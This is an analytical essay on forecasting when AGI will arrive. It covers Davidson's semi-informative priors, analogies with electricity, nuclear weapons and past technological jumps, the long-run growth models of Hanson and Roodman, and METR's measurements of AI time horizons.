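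Changing what counts as a trial has a larger effect. AI research has grown quickly, so a year in the 2020s contains far more work than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs. If every researcher-year counted equally while the field grew exponentially, most of the probability would fall within a period of about twenty years, and he sees no reason to be that confident about the timing.

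To choose a first-trial probability for the new unit, Davidson assumes that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, should get the same forecast as it did with calendar years. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research is growing at about 11% a year. At that rate, the field does about two and a half ordinary years of research every calendar year. This adds past failures, which lowers the forecast, but also adds attempts in the coming decade, which raises it. At a = 300 the second effect is larger, and Davidson's estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. The same calculation for 2027 to 2036 gives about 5%, compared with 2.6% using calendar years.

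Davidson also uses computing power as a unit of effort, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This requires converting between computing power and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. If the most expensive system by 2036 costs $100 million to train, he puts the chance of AGI by then at 7%, rising to 13% if it costs $100 billion. Valuing a doubling of computing power as highly as a doubling of research would raise these figures to 13% and 22%. His central estimate for this unit is 15%, which also averages in versions based on the computation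 done by brains and by evolution.

Davidson's overall estimate combines all three units. He gives each of them 30% of the initial weight and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. The 1% comes from a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computing power and a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible. The 18% comes from a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly late start dates. Davidson sets the weights by intuition. He also calculates that his central estimate would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

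### What the count leaves out

At the end of 2020 the most heavily trained AI system Davidson knew of was GPT-3, a language model. By 2026 AI systems could complete software tasks that take skilled people about three hours. Over the same six years, the calculated chance of AGI within the next decade fell from 2.67% to 2.63% with yearly trials and a = 300, and from 5.1% to 5.0% when counting researcher-years at a steady 11% growth. Both figures fell because the calculation treats the progress of those years only as further failures to build AGI.

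Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do. He asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He acknowledges that some people consider how close systems are to AGI, and how fast they are improving, the most important evidence. In 2021, he thought leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high, because existing systems were obviously not about to become AGI. Someone who thinks today's systems are close to AGI would say the omission now makes those probabilities too low.

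The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, even though researchers had hardly started in 1957. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%, and the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because these versions make early success less likely and later success more likely.

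These versions assume that nobody knows how many achievements remain. Suppose instead that three were still missing in 2020, after 64 years of work on each, and that they were unrelated. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one advance could solve all three problems, the chance would be about 20%. The forecast can therefore depend more on opinions about what AI still lacks, and whether the gaps are connected, than on the seventy years of history.

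A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objects that there was no clear-cut first trial, so giving it a probability makes no sense and the result is useless. The commenter is right that there was no clear-cut first trial, but nobody has to judge the first year directly. Davidson got his first-trial probability of 1/300 by asking how likely a serious field is to succeed within a century, which people can at least discuss. He also says the model doesn't need trials, since its formula is just one way of spreading probability over the amount of effort AGI might need. He expects any other reasonable way to change his answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits he hasn't proved this.

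The method is also insensitive to the exact definition of AGI. Davidson concedes that making AGI slightly easier or harder to achieve might not change his judgements at all, yet the surveys of AI researchers put two similar-sounding targets 69 years apart. Nobody knows how well the method would have worked in the past. Davidson suggests checking what it would have predicted for each technology that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he didn't do this himself.

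Karnofsky defends Davidson's estimate as a starting point. Many people say that a claim as wild as transformative AI this century needs extraordinary evidence, and he uses Davidson's figures to work out how much. In 2021 he put the probability at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100, compared with Davidson's 8% and 20%. His target was AI that can automate scientific research, which is somewhat easier to achieve than Davidson's AGI. He concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous.

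A forecaster can check this by multiplying the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI arrives by the date than if it doesn't. Going from 8% to 10% requires evidence only about 1.3 times more likely. Going from 20% to two-thirds changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, which requires evidence eight times more likely. A positive result from a medical test that is right nine times out of ten multiplies the odds by nine, so Karnofsky's conclusion seems fair even for 2100 if the evidence about AI is about as informative as such a test.

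The same arithmetic works for the coming decade, where a chance of 10/380 means odds of 1 to 37. Evidence ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't would raise the chance to about 21%, while evidence twice as likely would raise it to only 5%. Davidson's method doesn't determine which ratio is right. The further evidence he suggests includes expert surveys, estimates of the computing power AGI would need, and economic trends. A forecaster who starts from the computing-power version of his method has to be careful with those estimates, because that version already includes the growth of computing power.

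## What earlier technologies suggest

Davidson's method counts years of failed attempts and leaves out what happened after earlier inventions succeeded, which is the history that analogies use. A complete analogy has a past case, a mechanism that AI supposedly shares with it, and a prediction that follows from the mechanism. People often leave out the mechanism. "AI is like electricity" could mean that AI will reach every industry, that it will take decades to bring economic benefits, or that a few utilities will end up selling it. Each prediction needs a different mechanism, and stating it lets others check whether it applies to AI.

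### Electricity and the factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes why computers puzzled economists at the time. Measured productivity growth had almost vanished just as major innovations were appearing in microelectronics, communications, materials and biotechnology. David, an economic historian, thought electricity had followed the same pattern. According to an article on History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

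The lag came from how factories worked. One huge steam engine drove a whole production line through shafts and belts, so the machines all ran at the same speed and owners stacked them on several floors around the engine. According to *The Productivity Paradox*, an unsigned summary of David's argument, the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric drive and kept the old layout. They gained little, and by 1900 less than 5% of factory drive was electric. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The summary puts the whole lag at forty years.

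The forty-year figure counts from the first commercial electric power in the 1880s to the 1920s. Sarma and colleagues count from the first use in factories and get two to four decades. The reason for the delay is more useful than its length. A technology that can do many things brings its benefits only after its users have reorganised their work, which is slow.

David already knew that computers had disappointed when he chose electricity as the comparison, so the similarity between the two delays is weak evidence. But the comparison also implied that computers would eventually raise productivity, which nobody knew in 1990. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, then slowed again about ten years later, which partly supports the comparison. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, David treated both machines as "general purpose engines" around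 which a whole economy reorganises. Sceptics replied that electrification and computerisation had little in common.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same mechanism to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when people change what they do because the technology exists.

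On this account, the slow part is getting from one stage to the next. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Firms then have to learn what the product is good for and change their routines, which they do most slowly where mistakes could kill someone. In a summary of the argument by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, the speed of adoption determines the speed of change, as it did with electrification, cars and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

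Their account also implies that new capabilities should come first, then products, then early users, and finally the reorganisation of whole industries, with safety-critical industries last. A sudden improvement in models should not cause an equally sudden improvement in productivity. These predictions are easier to test than the claim that AI resembles electricity.

The account implies much less about what the effects will be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that social effects emerge from how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. They note that AI companions and the harm from chatbots that flatter users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

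Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI's impacts arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that a technology could have gradual effects at first and very unusual ones later. The reply concedes a good deal, including that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields.

A more direct challenge to the mechanism is that capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own adoption. It might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, redesign the firm's routines and teach people the new ones. If so, the lag should shorten as AI improves.

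How much AI could shorten the delay depends on which obstacles are left. As an invented example, if reorganising an industry takes thirty years, half of that might go on design, software and training, and the other half on construction, regulatory approval and agreement on who is liable for the system's mistakes. AI that did all the work in the first half instantly would still leave fifteen years. It could draft an application to a regulator, for instance, but the regulator would still have to approve it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers about AGI treat it as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. A forecaster who expects the second half to shrink as well has to explain why institutions would allow it.

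Adoption by 2025 and 2026 fits the early part of Narayanan and Kapoor's order. People took up chatbots and AI code editors quickly, and some used them for things nobody had planned. According to Jotwell's review, Narayanan and Kapoor judge that most advances in generative AI so far count as invention, with a little innovation, and that diffusion is still a distant goal. But both sides expected individuals to start using AI quickly, so a count of users can't settle the dispute. The time between a new capability and a change in how firms organise their work would be better evidence. If that time stays constant as models improve, AI isn't removing the obstacles, but if it shortens with each generation of models, the electricity comparison will become steadily less useful.

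### How often technologies jump

The example of electricity suggests that AI will affect the economy slowly, but it provides little evidence about whether AI's capabilities will grow smoothly. AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in past technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

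The group measures a jump by how many years early it came. Take a technology that had been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth at the old rate. Since five years had passed anyway, the jump is 95 years:

Size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

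For a trend that had been growing exponentially, the group does the same calculation with doublings instead of units. It counts a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. It calls a jump robust if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists these events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

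Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. That figure overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. On average, a trend had about one such jump every thousand years. But large robust jumps made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend, which may be more useful for forecasting a milestone. For a capability that hasn't yet reached the milestone, 14% is a rough starting estimate, and probably a high one, of the chance that it gets there in a single large jump.

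People could have foreseen some jumps by tracking a different measure. Aeroplanes got faster gradually after 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of 30 miles an hour, about the same as the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the trend. AI could cause a similar jump if it improves steadily at a task but people can't hand the task over until it is reliable enough.

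In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky hopes to forecast transformative AI from trends in underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of AI models. Water at 150 degrees Fahrenheit shows no sign of bubbling, but someone who sees the temperature rising and knows that water boils at 212 can predict the bubbles. Similarly, hospitals were not yet overflowing with Covid-19 patients in January 2020, but case counts were already growing fast enough to suggest that they would be. Forecasting AI this way is harder because nobody knows its equivalent of the boiling point.

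Two of the trends AI Impacts studied concerned AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped ahead of their trend by ten years or more, though a four-year jump in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to the method, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years.

These two results offer limited reassurance because the measure makes jumps hard to find in fast-moving fields. Where performance doubles every year, a jump equal to 100 years of progress would require improvement by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A ten-year jump would require a roughly thousandfold improvement. AI could therefore advance suddenly enough to catch governments unprepared and still not count as a moderate jump.

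Fifteen of the 38 trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should expect faster progress afterwards than before.

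### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the study. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of weight of that explosive. The highest value rose from about 0.5 to just under 2 over roughly eleven centuries, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. Grace (2015) counts this as fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, followed by more than eleven at once. At the earlier rate of about one doubling every 600 years, eleven doublings would have taken nearly 7,000 years, close to the figure AI Impacts gives.

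The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If explosives had been improving by a fixed amount each year, about 0.0015, the same jump would have equaled about three million years of progress. The result also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence is weak. A technology can become much more capable without offering more for the money, which matters for AI because employers care about price.

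Grace suggests several possible causes of the jump. Physicists had recently discovered fission, which releases energy from atomic nuclei, whereas earlier explosives used chemical energy. By the time people understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material, so half the necessary amount doesn't produce half the explosion.

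Only some of these features carry over to AI. Companies already spend heavily on it, so the effort can't suddenly grow from almost nothing to something huge. Nobody knows whether AI research will turn up anything as new as fission. A threshold is possible, but no one has shown where it would be.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that the usual comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made, concerns the chain reaction in a single nuclear pile, not the history of explosives. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if each causes more than one. A small addition of uranium can therefore turn an almost inert pile into an extremely reactive one. The corresponding claim about AI is that improvements in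 AI could start to produce further improvements faster than they run out. The 7,000-year jump is no evidence for that claim, but models of AI-driven research can address it.

Even people who think the nuclear comparison is apt disagree about which part of it to use. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, rejects the comparison with nuclear war because it suggests one sudden, extreme event. It compares AI to nuclear winter instead, with disruption spreading through global systems in complicated ways. The choice of comparison affects whether people look for one decisive moment or a series of failures in systems that depend on one another.

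### A steamship and a curve that goes to infinity

The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships. But the growth rate of those warships had itself been rising, along a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

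A curve that fitted past ship sizes well, and implied that ships would become infinitely large, was useless a decade later. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cables. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Some economists have found the same kind of curve in the history of the world economy.

### Two models of long-run growth

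World output grew faster under farming than it had among hunter-gatherers, and it has grown much faster still since the industrial revolution. Because growth has sped up before, AI might speed it up again. This argument appears in two well-known models, which differ in how growth speeds up.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper that he revised several times up to December 2000, treats history as a few long periods of steady growth. In his preferred version from May 2000, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry has a doubling time of 6.3 years. To join two periods he combines their outputs, x and y, with the formula

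C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula is simple addition. A higher a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and workers, and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that the switch to industry was more gradual because industry and farming helped each other grow.

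Hanson bases his forecast on the earlier jumps in growth rate. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting (224,000 / 909), and industry about 144 times as fast as farming (909 / 6.3). If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), refers to a doubling time measured in days.

This forecast is less precise than it looks. Hanson's other model, which adds four exponentials together, fits the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, and its estimates of the next doubling time range from about two and a half weeks to four years. The dates are even less precise. His preferred model puts the next transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common, and the first two dates had already passed when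 he published them.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate modes with one continuous process in which a larger economy grows faster. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If B is 0, growth is steady. Using data back to 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. At that value, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, each time output doubles, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If that doubling took 19 years, the next would take 13, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many future doublings would fit into about 41 years, so the equation makes output infinite around 2060.

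Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, gives a median date of 2047 for output to explode. It puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, though that figure assumes the equation is right. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, since that would violate the laws of physics. He takes the result to mean that the economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly, perhaps through AI, or collapse.

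Hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity at a finite date, have a poor forecasting record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is weeks away, and population is growing by about 1% a year. The best hyperbolic curve Hanson could fit to world output reached infinity in 2004.

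### Why the same data support two forecasts

Historians have good figures for world output only for the last century or two. For earlier times, economists estimate the population and assume that most people lived close to subsistence, so the output series mostly reflects population. The population figures are also weak. Those for the period before 10,000 BC came from a single 1960 article until Hanson replaced them with two estimates from genetics and anthropology, which cover nearly two million years. Growth seems to have been faster after 1 AD than before, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of that year could change this conclusion, and the true error may be larger.

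In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller concedes that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may add little to an argument in words. He also explains that a good fit proves less than it seems to, because anyone can make any curve fit, even the Manhattan skyline, by attributing whatever is left over to error. A real test requires stating beforehand how large and how frequent the errors should be, which Roodman's more complicated model tries to do.

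The recent data are much better, and they are evidence against accelerating growth. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. A comment under *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy grew by a little under 6% in 1955 and has since doubled about four times, while its growth rate has fallen by almost half. Under the earlier pattern, four doublings would have clearly raised the growth rate.

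Both models also implied faster recent growth than the world has had. In Hanson's preferred version, industry caught up with the older growth mode in 2020, at which point his formula makes the overall growth rate the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. For Roodman's simple equation to reach infinity in 2047, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Hanson's theory can more easily explain a long period of steady growth, since it expects such periods between jumps, while each further decade of steady growth is evidence against a theory of continuous acceleration.

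AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to recent stagnation. Asking why growth sped up, and why it later stopped speeding up, makes the choice easier. The standard explanation for the acceleration is that more people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and better technology feeds more people. The economist Michael Kremer tested this using data for the whole world and by comparing regions that the sea had cut off from one another for thousands of years. He found that the regions with larger starting populations had made more technological progress.

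The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in 2015–2020, so more output no longer produced many more researchers. AI could repair the loop, since a company with more money could buy more computers to do the research. The growth record therefore suggests that growth might start to accelerate again if AI can replace human workers, including researchers, but it contains no information about when AI will be able to do so.

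Roodman considers the objection that new ideas are getting harder to find. Estimates from American data suggest that, in his model, doubling the level of technology cuts the return on further research about eightfold. In his example economy, stagnation would become stable only if the cut were about 500-fold. But that example assumes that more output leads to more people, capital and technology, and the assumption about people has failed.

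### Testing an analogy

A past case is weaker evidence if someone chose it after reaching their conclusion. People who expect AI to arrive suddenly tend to cite nuclear weapons, while people who expect it to arrive slowly cite electricity. AI Impacts did better by applying a fixed measure to every case on its list, including those where change turned out to be smooth, such as penicillin, which caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Its sample still isn't neutral, because the group was looking for sudden changes.

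Even where AI resembles an earlier technology, forecasters need to check whether the cause of the earlier outcome also applies to AI. Electricity and AI both have many uses, but electricity's forty-year lag came from the need to rebuild factories. Firms that use AI through existing computers have less to rebuild. The comparison is stronger where firms do have to reorganise, as a hospital would if it let AI make diagnoses.

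Rival analogies help because they predict different things. A forecaster who likes one should be able to say what its rivals imply and what result would make her give it up:

| Analogy | What it implies for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Large productivity gains come decades after the capability | Industries reorganise within a few years of each new capability |
| Jump in explosive power | One invention takes capability far beyond the earlier trend | New systems keep landing close to the trend |
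| Chain reaction | Progress speeds up sharply once AI does enough of the research | AI does most of the research and progress stays at its old pace |
| Hanson's growth modes | Growth stays steady, then becomes many times faster | AI replaces most workers and growth stays near its present rate for decades |
| Roodman's acceleration | Growth rises as the economy gets larger | World output doubles again without faster growth |

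Several of these tests can't begin until AI is far more capable. An analogy that nobody can test before then may still help people imagine what could happen, but its supporters shouldn't claim that present events confirm it.

### When "AI is different" is a good answer

Critics complain that people who expect AI to change everything can dismiss any comparison with earlier technologies. When told that past inventions took decades to spread, these people can answer that AI will be clever enough to get around the obstacles, and that if present systems don't, future ones will. Neither past cases nor present evidence could then count against their view, and people looking at the same facts can reach almost any probability. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about the causes of past events, so people reasoning from first principles about an unprecedented event should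 expect to do worse. This argument also weakens historical analogies, which depend on knowing why the past case turned out as it did.

However, no earlier technology has taken over research. Computers helped with it, but people still chose the problems and made the discoveries. If AI takes over that work, comparisons with periods when human researchers set the pace will no longer hold. Electricity and television weren't built to think, so the fact that they didn't automate thinking doesn't show that AI can't.

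It is reasonable to argue that AI is different from earlier technologies if one specifies which step AI changes and what people would then see. The claim that AI can do research is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how quickly inventions will come. It is a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of how quickly hospitals will adopt them, since a shortage of inventions wasn't what delayed the electrification of factories. Doubting adoption forecasts requires an argument that AI will also speed up building, regulation and the winning of people's trust.

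Stating the expected difference in advance also stops people from changing it later. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider their assumptions about long timelines: AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Someone who thinks AI will break the old pattern should expect to see these signs fairly soon, and should say how soon the rest of the economy would change. A sceptic should say whether these signs would change her mind and, if not, what would.

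## Extending measured trends

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving now, which analogies with earlier technologies can't show. A forecaster can extend a measured trend without knowing why it has been rising, but she needs evidence that such trends tend to continue and an idea of how wrong her forecast is likely to be.

### How predictable past technologies were

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. For each one, they pretended to be at a past date, calculated the trend from the previous six years of data, and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

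They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the technology's steady rate of improvement, and the shock is that year's random deviation from that rate. The effect of a shock lasts, so a technology that has a bad year starts the next year from a worse position and does not tend to return to its earlier trend line.

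A forecast for t years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The shocks add up, and after t years their total has t times the variance of a single shock. The forecaster also misjudges the drift, because she has only m yearly changes to estimate it from. That mistake repeats every year, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of t. If K is the standard deviation of one year's shock, the two sources together give

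variance of the forecast error = K² × (t + t²/m)

METR's series for AI starts in 2019, so m is about 7. For a forecast two years ahead, the bracket is 2 + 4/7, or about 2.6. For seven years ahead it is 14, and each source contributes half. Beyond seven years, the misjudged drift contributes more than half.

Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, K was roughly three-quarters of a technology's yearly improvement, which makes it possible to express the typical error (one standard deviation) in years of progress:

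| Years ahead | t + t²/7 | Typical error, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 3.7 |

Real errors were larger than the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Squared errors were about twice as large, which raises the typical error of a five-year forecast to about three years of progress. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for these runs, a single formula described the errors well across very different technologies. Using 33 years of data on solar panels, whose cost had been falling by about 10% a year, they estimated only a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

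The test probably makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only the technologies that had improved over their whole record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have known. Nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, was among the 13 they dropped. Even among the technologies they kept, progress was slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about eleven years ahead.

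Agreement between two extrapolations is weaker evidence than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on a product's cumulative production. When one method was too optimistic, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount.

### How METR measures a time horizon

AI capability, unlike cost, has no natural unit, so METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

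Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours would make it a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks they had no timings for. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or failure.

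For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the system's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the system has a 20% chance of success on a five-hour task and an 80% chance on a 12-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. In METR's data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

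The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single horizon. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every system's measured horizon is too long, but the growth rate changes little.

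A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour is closer to one that can do half of all one-hour tasks and can't do the rest than to one with an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 systems and a larger set of 228 tasks. When a system tried the same task repeatedly, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with chances given by the fitted curve, that would have happened in only about 60% of cases.

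Nguyen and Fithian also found that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects what a horizon means more than the trend itself. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling.

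### From twelve hours to a working month

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. An AI system with this horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as they do. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings.

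The date depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days from the whole series since 2019, 131 days from models released since 2023, and 89 days from those released since 2024. Later estimates are around four months. The last column below assumes the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, which adds 2.3 doublings.

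| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | May 2029 |

The rates in the top and bottom rows are a little out of date because METR corrected a modelling error in March 2026. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's October data, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours in January's table. Lower recent horizons imply slower growth, so the dates in those two rows are probably slightly early.

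The spread in the first column is thirteen months. Judging by Farmer and Lafond's technologies, a forecast one or two years ahead is ordinarily off by about that much, so the true date could easily fall outside the spread. Kwa and colleagues gave an interval for the milestone about two years wide, centred on mid-2029, and warned that it left out most of their uncertainty. They were more worried that the trend would change or wouldn't apply to real work.

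The trend has since sped up. On the revised task suite, o3 had a horizon of about two hours when it came out in April 2025. Extending the 207-day trend from there gives 5.4 hours for February 2026, less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The forecast fell short by about eight months of progress at the old rate, roughly the error that Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts.

A related forecast did worse. Researchers measured the time horizon of AI systems that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Their median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the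 tasks.

### When the tasks run out

The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, so the suite can't test whether an AI system can do a month's work. It was already unreliable for much shorter tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could complete almost all of its tasks. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

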